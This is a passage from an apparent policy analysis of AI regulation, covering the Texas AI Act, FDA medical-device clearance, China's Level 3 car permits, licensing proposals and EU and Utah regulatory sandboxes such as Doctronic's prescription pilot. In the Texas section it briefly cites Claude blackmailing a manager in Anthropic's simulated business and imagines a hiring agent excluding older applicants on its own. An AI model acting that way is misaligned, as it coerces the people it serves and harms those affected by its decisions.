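Defenders also argue that existing law covers most harms, since fraud is illegal with or without AI. That is often true, and the Texas attorney general has relied heavily on existing law. But it fails in cases like the hiring tool, because older law may require proof of intent or protect some groups better than others, and lawyers wrote much of it with human decision-makers in mind.

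The third reason is that approval favours large, established companies, because they can afford lawyers and long delays. Capriglione's first bill partly addressed this by exempting small businesses, but a start-up selling to a large employer would still have faced requests for the documents the employer needed.

The usual objection to a prohibition list is that harm occurs before lawmakers ban it, and in Texas the wait can be long. The legislature normally meets every second year, and its next regular session starts in January 2027. If someone noticed a new harm in July 2025 and lawmakers followed the same timetable as for this Act, a ban would take effect in January 2028, 30 months later. With the invented figures used earlier to compare the two defaults, the expected loss per unlisted use would be 0.05 × 100 × 30 = 150, against 57 under a positive list. A special session could shorten the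 wait, and a successful lawsuit under older law would reduce the loss.

Intent is also hard to prove, because few companies write down that they want to discriminate. The attorney general can demand descriptions of a system's purpose, training data, outputs and known limitations, and the measurements its maker uses. These would help to expose a tool designed to score age, but would reveal less about a company that deliberately avoided testing for age discrimination. The Act does encourage testing, by protecting companies that discover their own violations through it.

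Victims may never learn that AI was involved. This is the most serious objection because it weakens even the bans that Texas chose to adopt. A private employer does not have to tell applicants that software rejected them, yet the attorney general can use the Act's investigative powers only after receiving a complaint through an online form, which the office had until 1 September 2026 to publish. A 58-year-old who assumes that a recruiter read her CV has no reason to file a complaint. Texas could require employers to disclose their use of AI without giving up its permissive default.

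### Systems without a single purpose

The Act has no separate rules for general-purpose models, and its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents. Its prohibitions depend on what the people behind a system intend, so nobody has to classify the system first. If a manager tells a general chatbot to reject everyone over 50, the employer faces the same ban as a company that bought a specialised tool to do it.

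The chatbot's maker is not liable in that case, because the Act protects a defendant when another person uses its system in a forbidden way. The maker does not need safeguards or a usage policy to get this protection. An American chatbot company therefore has little need under this Act to copy a list of forbidden uses into its contracts, though the EU's draft guidelines encourage it to do so.

The intent test works badly when the agent chooses the harmful method. Suppose the employer asks an agent to fill a vacancy quickly, and the agent decides to skip anyone who graduated before 1995. Neither the employer nor the maker wanted to exclude older people, so there is probably no violation of the list. The same would be true if an agent threatened a manager with blackmail, as Claude did in Anthropic's simulated business. Other laws might still make someone pay for the damage.

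Another defence could excuse even companies that intended harm. A defendant is not liable if it "discovers" a violation through feedback from someone who believes one has occurred. Read literally, this might cover a company that learns of its violation from a customer's complaint, and the sentence does not require the company to fix anything. A court would probably look for a narrower reading. The Act also gives everyone a presumption of reasonable care, though Driscoll advises companies that they earn it by following a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency. The Act mentions that framework only as a condition of protection for violations a company finds through an internal review.

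### Lawsuits under an older law

By 5 June 2026, according to Driscoll, nobody had faced a lawsuit or penalty under the Act, and no case appears to have followed since. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, has still pursued technology companies. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) describes several actions within days of each other in May, including suits against Netflix and Meta under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection law.

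Paxton used the same law against OpenAI on 23 October. Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* that the state alleges OpenAI markets ChatGPT as safe although its safeguards fail to protect people, including children. Texas is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, much less than the new Act's maximum. But the consumer law does not require the state to prove that OpenAI aimed to encourage suicide or violence, which would be very difficult to prove.

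Texas has also asked the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to require approval from a court-appointed expert for each new OpenAI model. If the court agreed, OpenAI would need permission before every release, although Texas's AI law requires no such approval. That would be a large change to make through a single lawsuit, since lawmakers rejected far milder duties in 2025.

The case also shows how much depends on the attorney general, since nobody else can enforce the Texas Act. Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton was running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. Texas had taken no action over the sexualised images made with Musk's Grok, while California's attorney general had opened an investigation. The allegations against OpenAI may still be sound.

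### Washington and the states

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws through lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. The order also required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by March 2026. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a law firm's summary, expected the main targets to be requirements for bias testing, impact assessments and transparency. Texas had dropped nearly all of these requirements from its bill.

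Colorado's AI law was the only one the executive order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). That law requires companies to disclose, report and prevent discrimination by AI in areas such as lending, admissions and hiring. In April, the Justice Department joined Musk's company xAI in challenging it. The federal government does not appear to have brought a similar case against Texas. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and the law firm Baker Botts advised companies that the Texas rules remain fully enforceable unless a court intervenes.

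Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that in June two members of the House of Representatives published a draft bill that would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Most of the Texas bans cover both developing and deploying a system. Under such a law, Texas might still be able to sue an employer that used the hiring tool to exclude older people, but not the tool's maker. A Senate draft goes further and would override state AI laws while giving the federal government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

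When Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill in June 2025, he wrote that he would instruct state agencies to do what was necessary to protect Texas's federal funding if federal law prohibited states from enforcing AI rules.

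## Approval one use at a time: medical devices and automated driving

A company in Texas can use AI for almost anything, but it needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that looks for tumours in X-rays. American law on medical devices works largely as a positive list, and so do China's rules on self-driving cars. Both have produced approvals, which are better evidence about this kind of list than general arguments.

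### How a medical use gets onto the list

The FDA authorises a product for an "intended use". One example is UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app, a doctor enters the insulin type, doses and blood sugar targets, and the app gives the patient instructions based on that plan. The app requires a prescription, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it. To sell it to them, the company would have to apply to the FDA again, even if the software hardly changed.

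A maker can take one of three main routes.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the old one |
| De Novo | The type of device is new, with low or moderate risk | It is safe and effective under controls that later makers inherit |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | It is safe and effective, normally with clinical trials |

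UpDoc's maker took the 510(k) route and compared the app with d-Nav, an older insulin system. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of 1,247 AI devices, or 96 per cent, had also come through 510(k). In the second quarter of 2026, 84 out of 86 did, according to *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a report by the consultancy Innolitics.

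The FDA received UpDoc's application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app 85 days later, on 23 December, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. The agency aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days and a De Novo request within 150, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to answer questions. Makers also need time to prepare their evidence, especially for De Novo requests, which usually include studies.

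The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in its September 2026 update, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The latest breakdown by specialty is from the end of March, when radiology had 1,164 of the 1,524 devices (76 per cent), according to RT Medical, a radiology software company. Lee and Youn (2026) found some growth in other specialties between 2023 and 2025, but radiology still accounted for 614 of 792 authorisations. The 510(k) route may reinforce radiology's lead, because the maker of a new X-ray tool has plenty of earlier devices to compare it with.

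### Updates within agreed limits

The FDA deals with frequent updates through a "predetermined change control plan", in which the maker describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application.

UpDoc's plan allows the app's maker to add languages, refer to newly approved insulins, accept readings from other devices and raise the maximum dose doctors can set. Each update must pass every automated test, and the app must still calculate doses by fixed rules. Letting a language model choose the dose would therefore require another review.

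This is a sensible compromise for changes that a maker can describe in advance. It is harder to apply when a supplier replaces the language model in a product, because nobody can list everything the new model will do differently. UpDoc's plan does not mention such a replacement. Innolitics found these plans in only 12 of the 86 authorisations from the second quarter of 2026.

### How much a clearance proves

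To get a 510(k) clearance, a device must be similar enough to an older one, which is a weaker standard than showing that patients do better with it. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched a trial register and the medical literature for every AI device the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Twelve had peer-reviewed publications, and three had been studied for outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital.

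The other 1,354 devices may still be useful. Their makers may have unpublished data, and a program that measures the width of a tumour mainly has to measure it correctly. The public record can also leave out research. For UpDoc, the FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and relies on software documents and tests with users, but *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (Innolitics, 2026) includes clinical research in its history of the product.

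Still, the gap is large, and it matters outside the United States too. Lunde warns that FDA clearance often opens the way to sales in poorer countries, where nobody may have checked whether the device works for local patients. The comparison of defaults, which used invented numbers, was based on the assumption that regulators reach the right answer if they have enough time. The FDA usually answers the easier question of whether a new device resembles an old one.

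### Software the FDA does not review

Congress took some medical software off the FDA's list in 2016. A program is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
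4. It lets that professional check the reasons instead of relying mainly on the software.

Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a program that gives one specific answer instead of a set of options still fails the third condition. But the agency no longer intends to enforce its rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. A program may therefore predict a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood tests without FDA review. Predicting the risk for the next 24 hours still requires review because, the FDA reasons, a doctor is unlikely to have time in urgent cases to check the basis for a recommendation.

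The law firm Covington (2026) considers this a softer version of the same approach. But the policy leaves the maker to judge, at least at first, whether a case has only one appropriate answer. The FDA could also start enforcing again without a change in the law, so a company that relies on its leniency is less secure than one with a clearance.

### Chatbots that give medical advice

The same guidance counts software that gives medical recommendations to patients as a device. That seems to cover much of what chatbots do. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). In January OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can read a user's medical records, and said the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The FDA has not required clearance for it.

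*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an article from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues that this disclaimer should not be enough. The FDA may infer an intended use from a product's design and from what its maker knows about customers. OpenAI knows that people ask about their symptoms, and the article contends that the product lacks safeguards to stop them from using it for diagnosis. The legal argument is plausible, but it would apply well beyond ChatGPT Health, because the makers of every popular chatbot know the same thing about their users. They would need clearance for a very wide range of conditions or have to make their chatbots refuse to discuss even common symptoms such as a cough.

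*Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, published by the advocacy group Free the People, objects to the present rules for the opposite reason. Because the rules depend on intent, a company that openly improves its chatbot's ability to diagnose takes a legal risk. The two articles propose opposite remedies but describe the same weakness. UpDoc's maker had to satisfy the FDA because it stated a narrow medical purpose, while OpenAI disclaimed a medical purpose and reached far more people.

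The FDA has authorised at least one product that contains a large language model. In June 2026 the maker of UpDoc described it as the first cleared software device with patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). The FDA's summary describes a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service" without mentioning a language model. Innolitics concludes that the conversational part is built around a dosing system that follows the doctor's protocol. A general-purpose model can thus enter a positive list as part of a product with a narrow task, but the clearance does not cover other uses of the model, such as advising on heart disease.

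A more ambitious system, Cognita Chest X-Ray, is still awaiting approval. It is a generative model that assesses X-rays and drafts reports. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that the FDA gave it a "breakthrough" designation in March. This designation gives a maker closer contact with the agency but no right to sell.

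In August the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI in devices. Its discussion paper, which Lenz (2026) summarises in *Regulating a Moving Target*, would rank a function by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. As in a doctor's training, a system would first take standard tests of medical knowledge and safety, and then have to be shown to work on real patients' data, with simulated patients or in a clinical study. The FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz doubts that it will, because it has been reluctant to do so for other devices.

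Tests of general competence suit a chatbot better than comparison with an older device does, but the FDA would still judge the finished product for its intended use. Developers of general models could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file about a model, but according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), this would not authorise the model for any use. The paper does not change policy by itself, and the FDA had received hundreds of comments by November, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

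### Cars approved for particular roads

China's first permits for conditionally automated cars are even narrower than an FDA clearance. On 15 December 2025 the industry ministry, MIIT, approved two electric saloons with "Level 3" automation. At this level the car drives itself under defined conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over when prompted. The table combines details from China Daily and Monika (2025), *China approves first L3 autonomous passenger cars for limited public deployment*.

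| | Changan's Deepal SL03 | BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed when driving itself | 50 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Traffic | Congestion, in a single lane | A single lane |
| City | Chongqing | Beijing |
| Roads | Parts of the Inner Ring and New Inner Ring Expressways and Yudu Avenue | Designated expressways, including parts of the Airport North Line and the Daxing Airport Expressway |

The driver has to take over if the traffic jam clears and the Deepal can go faster than 50 km/h, and has to drive through an identical jam in another city. These limits waste some of the technology's value, because a system that can handle one congested expressway could probably handle many others. But they let MIIT examine the system on known roads and at limited speeds, where mistakes are likely to do less damage.

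The makers' own ride-hailing businesses, not private owners, were also due to operate the first cars, according to Tarantas News' *China greenlights Level 3 autonomous driving for Changan and BAIC EVs* (2025). On 23 December Beijing issued the first three number plates for Level 3 cars, all to Arcfox vehicles, as the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025) reports. MIIT does not appear to have approved a third model since.

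International rules will also change slowly. In November 2026 China, the EU, the United States and others asked for a mandate to revise two United Nations rules on automated driving, according to Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. They aim to have the first draft amendments by January 2028 and the last by January 2029.

Driving suits a positive list unusually well because a car can check whether it is being used as approved. It measures its speed and position, so the maker can program it not to drive itself on roads the approval doesn't cover. Limiting a chatbot to approved uses is harder because it cannot reliably determine whether somebody who describes a cough is ill, studying for an exam or writing a novel.

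### A licence for all high-risk AI

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose making prior approval the rule for high-risk AI in general. They would treat such a system as unlawful until its maker had shown that it was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction. The public could read the maker's justification or a summary of it.

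They take their definition of high-risk from the draft EU AI Act, although they criticise its list as rigid. The company that manages rented flats could therefore still rank repair requests without a licence, but it would need a licensed system to score tenants' credit. The proposal amounts to a positive list inside a regulated-use list, and it does not change the default for unlisted uses.

Malgieri and Pasquale argue that punishment after the event works badly for AI. Large companies can treat fines as a business cost. Regulators have fewer resources than the companies they supervise and can't easily inspect opaque systems, so they find only some abuses. Under a licence, the maker of the Dallas hiring tool would have to test it for discrimination before selling it, so older applicants would not depend on the Texas attorney general to prove intent.

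They also point out that a late ban can hurt the people it protects. When Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion app Replika and then ChatGPT in 2023, some users who had come to depend on them were distressed, as Chinese users were when their AI companions disappeared. Deciding early can avoid this harm, though a regulator may still have to withdraw a licence after millions of people have started using a product.

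A licence can also be more selective than a ban. Malgieri and Pasquale would consider allowing facial recognition for a specialised database of terrorists, but not for fining speeding drivers or finding benefit fraud. The EU's rules on police use of live facial recognition already work similarly.

### Objections to licensing

A common objection is delay. With the invented figures from the earlier comparison of the two defaults, an approval that took 2.8 months, as UpDoc's did, would mean a loss of 0.95 × 10 × 2.8 = 27 per unlisted use. That is less than the 30 lost under a prohibition list with a six-month ban. But if preparing the evidence took another nine months, the loss would rise to 112, far more than under either ban. UpDoc also had an older device to copy. The first maker to seek a licence for a hiring tool would have none, and the regulator would have to decide what counts as fair.

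Regulators may also lack the staff and expertise. At its recent rate of 86 AI devices a quarter, the FDA would need about 38 years to review the 13,000 agents that one Chinese manufacturer built in three months. Most of those agents would not be high-risk and so would not need review under the proposal, but the list of high-risk uses has to stay short for regulators to keep up. Malgieri and Pasquale would fund the work with licence fees, as drug companies' fees help to fund the FDA. They concede that Europe's standards bodies, which might have to take part, would need investment before they could judge questions of civil rights.

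Critics of licensing also fear that large companies will use it to keep out competitors. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest starting with the largest companies, for example those whose systems affect more than a million people. They would not exempt small firms altogether, because a start-up that scores students can do serious harm. But their suggestion to treat older systems as already licensed would help established companies, which could keep operating while newcomers applied.

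Evidence from existing approvals is mixed on whether they favour a few firms. China's first two permits went to state-owned carmakers while foreign applicants waited, according to All About Industries' *China Allows Autonomous Driving*, though those carmakers may have been ready sooner. In the United States, the first maker through the De Novo route helps shape the controls that its competitors must later meet. Yet 221 manufacturers shared the 295 clearances for AI devices in 2025, by a count that IntuitionLabs cites, so approval has not confined that market to a few large firms. The easy 510(k) route probably helps smaller firms, but it is also one reason the evidence behind many devices is thin.

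In some countries a licensing law could also conflict with the right to free speech. Malgieri and Pasquale compare a licence to a parade permit, which American courts accept if it serves public safety and does not favour a viewpoint. The comparison works better for face scanning than for chatbots, because chatbots produce text.

The hardest problem is that people can use a product for purposes its approval doesn't cover. A doctor may use a cleared device for something the FDA never examined, because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. Reason (2026) notes this limit in defending a service that uses AI to renew prescriptions. Under a general licensing law, a recruiter could avoid the licensed hiring tool and paste 300 CVs into an ordinary chatbot. Malgieri and Pasquale would make users as well as developers justify high-risk uses, so the recruiter would be breaking the law.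 But to enforce that law, a regulator would have to find out what people in thousands of offices type into chatbots.

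## Regulatory sandboxes in Europe and Utah

A regulatory sandbox allows one named project to run for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. It works as a very short positive list in which each entry covers one company's product. A competitor with the same product has to apply separately.

The term "regulatory sandbox" covers two different arrangements. Utah relaxes its rules by promising not to enforce certain licensing laws against a company that keeps to an agreed plan. The EU's sandboxes mainly provide advice and supervision. The AI Act still applies inside them, but the authority helps the company comply and does not fine it for honest mistakes. A company that the law keeps off the market needs Utah's kind, while the EU's is more useful to one that may sell its product but can't work out its duties. Neither is much use to a company that wants AI to rank repair requests, because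 nothing forbids it from starting.

### Advice and supervision in the EU

Article 57 of the AI Act requires each member state to have at least one sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, and the AI Omnibus moved it to 2 August 2027. A project goes through four steps:

1. *Entry.* Any provider that meets fair and transparent criteria may apply, and should hear back within three months. Small firms generally pay nothing.
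2. *The sandbox plan.* The provider and the authority agree on the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements, according to the definition in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.
3. *The trial.* The provider develops and tests its system before selling it. The authority advises on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and can stop the trial if nobody can reduce a serious risk.
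4. *The exit report.* The authority describes what the provider did, the results and the lessons.

Inspectors and testing bodies must take the exit report into account in the provider's favour, which should speed up later checks, although the report is not a certificate. The public sees it only if the provider and the authority both agree, so other companies may never learn what went wrong.

Suppose a firm uses a sandbox to test a tool that ranks job applicants. It follows the plan and the authority's advice on training data, but the advice is wrong and the tool breaks the Act. The authority can't fine the firm for that if the firm acted in good faith. If the data protection authority also supervised the trial and gave guidance, the firm is protected from fines under data protection law too. An applicant who suffered a loss because of the trial can still claim damages. This is fair, since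 the state gives up only its own penalty.

The high-risk duties for recruitment tools have been delayed until December 2027, so protection from fines is of little use to such a firm for now. This removes one of the main reasons to join a sandbox early.

Article 59 comes closest to relaxing a rule. It lets providers reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves a substantial public interest in a field such as health, energy or transport. They may do so only if anonymous or synthetic data would be inadequate, the personal data stays in a separate, protected environment, and the work does not lead to decisions about the people concerned. For example, a hospital's old records could help train a diagnostic system, but the trial could not change those patients' treatment.

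Providers can also test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox, under Articles 60 and 61. The Act's exemption for research and testing before a product goes on sale does not cover tests in real-world conditions, according to Osborne Clarke's text. The provider must send the national authority a test plan, including the places, people and period involved. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test may go ahead, unless national law requires explicit permission. The test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. Someone must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

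People in the test must give informed consent and may withdraw it at any time. Police may test without consent if asking for it would undermine the test, but then neither the test nor its outcome may harm anyone. Consent is a weaker safeguard in recruitment than in most settings, because an applicant who wants the job may not feel free to refuse.

### Spain's twelve projects

Spain started well before the deadline. Its government created a pilot sandbox by decree in 2023 and selected 12 high-risk projects in 2025. They came from essential services, biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure, machinery and diagnostic medical devices. Lawmakers later postponed the requirements that the companies were preparing to meet.

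The main result of Spain's sandbox was a set of 16 guides on subjects such as risk management and human oversight, which the country's AI supervisory agency published in December 2025. The guides are useful to companies that did not get one of the 12 places, because they can learn from those that did. But the guides can't show whether the 12 systems became safer or fairer, or whether the participating companies could have learned as much from good legal advice.

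Data protection authorities in France and Denmark have run similar AI sandboxes, with advice on privacy law as the main benefit. Utah's scheme is a better test of a positive list because, unlike any of these, it lets a company do something the law otherwise forbids.

### Utah's agreements

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was created in 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can set a rule aside only if the agency that regulates the field also signs the contract, called a regulatory mitigation agreement. For medical products, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The agreement lasts up to 12 months and the office may extend it twice, so a pilot can run for three years at most. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

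The sandbox is open to every regulated field, but most of the known projects are medical. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists two early ones: ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose certain dental conditions. According to Digital Policy Alert, ElizaChat's December 2024 agreement gave the company 30 days to correct the app if it held conversations that only a licensed therapist may hold.

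Doctronic runs the best-known pilot, in which its AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, which the parties signed in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The state relaxed three sets of rules.

| Rules | What the state agreed to |
|---|---|
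| Medical licensing | No action against Doctronic for letting AI authorise renewals without a licence |
| Telehealth | The AI counts as meeting the rules on taking a patient's history if it follows its agreed workflow, and need not give patients their medical records |
| Professional conduct | No action against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, if the doctor has no direct contact with the patient |

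The relief covers only renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs on the agreed list. The agreement does not protect Doctronic's public health chatbot, which had handled more than 14 million chats when the company applied.

The rule for doctors is the most questionable part. In its answers to the public, the office says that a licensed professional is responsible for every clinical tool and that their licensing standards are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with a promise not to enforce conduct rules against the doctors whose names appear on Doctronic's prescriptions. Patients can still sue, and the company must have insurance or set aside its own money for claims, but the licensing authority has given up one of its usual ways to keep doctors attentive.

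The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the terms for Nolla Health, whose AI goes beyond renewing prescriptions. Since 5 October it has been able to issue new ones for acne. Nolla may not sell patients' data or use its terms of service to limit its liability for medical harm. Its 12 months began when patients could first use the product. This corrected an oddity in the Doctronic contract, whose 12 months began on signature although the tool went live only in January 2026.

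### How the list widens

A patient who wants acne treatment from Nolla uploads photographs of their face and answers questions about their medical history. The AI calculates a severity score and recommends a treatment. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that severe or complicated cases go to a human doctor. The AI may choose only from a short list of medicines that patients put on their skin.

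In Utah's Nolla and Doctronic pilots, doctors check fewer of the AI's decisions as each pilot goes on. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the stages for Nolla, and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, gives some of the details about Doctronic.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may prescribe | Renewals of nearly 200 medicines | A short list of acne treatments |
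| A doctor approves first | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | The first 100 patients |
| Checks after that | A random sample of about 10 per cent | Every decision up to the 500th patient, then a weekly sample |
| What stays with a doctor | New prescriptions, changed doses, controlled drugs | Severe acne, medicines that are not topical |
| Price | $4 a renewal | From $4.99 a month |

This is a positive list that grows as evidence accumulates. A company moves to the next stage only if it meets the benchmarks in its agreement, and for Doctronic the office must also approve the move. A written amendment to the contract can add a drug or a condition without a vote in the legislature. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he hoped to open the service to patients from the age of 13, and that the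 company was exploring birth control. He also saw promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza.

Utah has also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. Butalbital can be habit-forming, and the state had promised to exclude addictive drugs, so it should not have been on the list. The correction is reassuring, but the mistake shows that an approved list needs as much scrutiny as the AI that uses it.

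The office also changed the rule for Doctronic's first stage. Originally doctors could stop approving each renewal in advance after 250 prescriptions in total, whereas now each group of medicines needs its own 250. Some simple statistics show why this matters. If doctors find no serious error in n similar cases, the highest error rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

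(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n.

After 250 clean renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.2 per cent. If those 250 were spread evenly over ten groups of medicines, each group would have only 25, and the rate in any one group could be as high as about 12 per cent. Nolla's first 100 patients can rule out a rate above about 3 per cent. That limit is reasonable for acne cream, where a mistake usually causes sore skin, but it would be far too high for heart medicine.

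The office applies the same reasoning when it decides what to test, requiring more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm and be harder to undo. So far it has kept controlled drugs, emergencies and unstable patients out of the prescribing pilots.

### What the first pilot has shown

The state's published findings on Doctronic are limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months of use. Doctronic's own analysis of cases where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed put the risk between none and "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the office judged that typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about convenience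 and help in several languages.

At that point a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. The lack of incidents is therefore evidence about the AI and the clinicians together, but very weak evidence about the AI alone. The disagreements are more informative because they show what might have happened without the check.

Even a high rate of agreement between doctors and AI would need careful interpretation, because the doctors work for the company and may have a legal reason to agree with the AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3 per cent when no AI was involved and 72.9 per cent when an AI had flagged the bleed. A doctor who knows this may hesitate to overrule an AI,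 even when the doctor is right. A better test would have some doctors decide before they see the AI's answer.

The company's earlier evidence is also inconclusive. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 online urgent-care visits, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study, and choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on the same blood pressure pills.

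The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the pilot agreement only after the fact, and it strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledged the next day that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The pilot continued despite the board's recommendation, and the AI office now describes the exchange as a feature of the arrangement.

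The objections changed the procedure. A working group of the board now discusses proposals with the office, and independent clinicians review them before anyone signs. KSL reports that board members helped develop the Nolla pilot.

One dispute was whether Doctronic's AI should need access to the health record kept by a patient's regular clinic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the advantages of such access against the information that clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is right if the AI replaces a hurried doctor who would not have opened the record, but too lenient if the patient would otherwise have seen a family doctor who knew about a recent fall or a second drug.

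Utah also can't waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that state and federal law both technically keep AI programs from handling prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic therefore depends on its contract with Utah, to which the FDA is not a party, and on the FDA's continued restraint.

### From pilots to a general rule

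A sandbox helps companies outside it only if the regulator turns what it learns into a rule for everyone. Using the invented figures from the earlier comparison of the two defaults, suppose a sandbox lets 5 per cent of a use go ahead for a year while everyone else waits. The expected harm is 0.05 × 0.05 × 100 × 12 = 3, but the gain forgone by the other 95 per cent is 0.95 × 0.95 × 10 × 12 = 108. The total of 111 is almost twice the 57 for a positive list with a six-month approval. If no general rule follows after the year, the loss grows by about 9 a month.

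The sandbox is the better choice only if officials could not have reached a reliable answer from documents in six months. This is quite plausible for an AI that prescribes medicine, since nobody had let one do so before. The same argument would be a weak justification for a year-long trial of software that books appointments.

Utah's AI office is supposed to turn its findings into proposals, and reports to the legislature each November. The state passed a law on mental health chatbots in 2025, within months of the ElizaChat agreement, which is quick but also means that the pilot can have contributed little evidence. The prescribing pilots may have more influence. On 24 November 2026 the office posted a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic explains that it would sort systems into three classes:

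- *Assistive* systems suggest a diagnosis or draft notes, and a licensed clinician decides before anything happens.
- *Directive* systems act before a clinician has looked, under an approved written protocol.
- *Integrated autonomous* systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

Under the draft, review counts only if a clinician evaluates each output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and can change or reject it. Checking afterwards, checking only a sample, and review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time do not count. The later stages of Nolla's pilot consist of checking afterwards and then checking a sample, so the draft would class the system as acting without meaningful review. The draft's standard is stricter than the EU's draft exemption for medical summaries and much clearer than China's "supportive" role for AI.

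Hospitals could use assistive systems under ordinary conditions, such as keeping a written record of which version is running and who must respond when it fails. Systems in the other two classes could operate only under a sandbox agreement. Companies and others who control such a system would count as health care providers, and an injured patient could recover full damages from any one of them.

The draft therefore turns some lessons into general rules but keeps the most important permission available only inside the sandbox. If the present time limits stayed in place, a system could prescribe safely for three years and use up its last extension, and the office would then have to stop it or find a way to renew an arrangement that was meant to be temporary. Lawmakers could avoid this by adding a permanent licence for systems that complete a pilot. The draft does not yet have a bill number,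 and the office describes it as open to change.

The number of pilots is growing. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three in early October that could eventually provide medicines or care plans without human review. Besides Doctronic and Nolla, the office lists Legion Health and August AI, which renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which offers assessments and physical therapy exercises.

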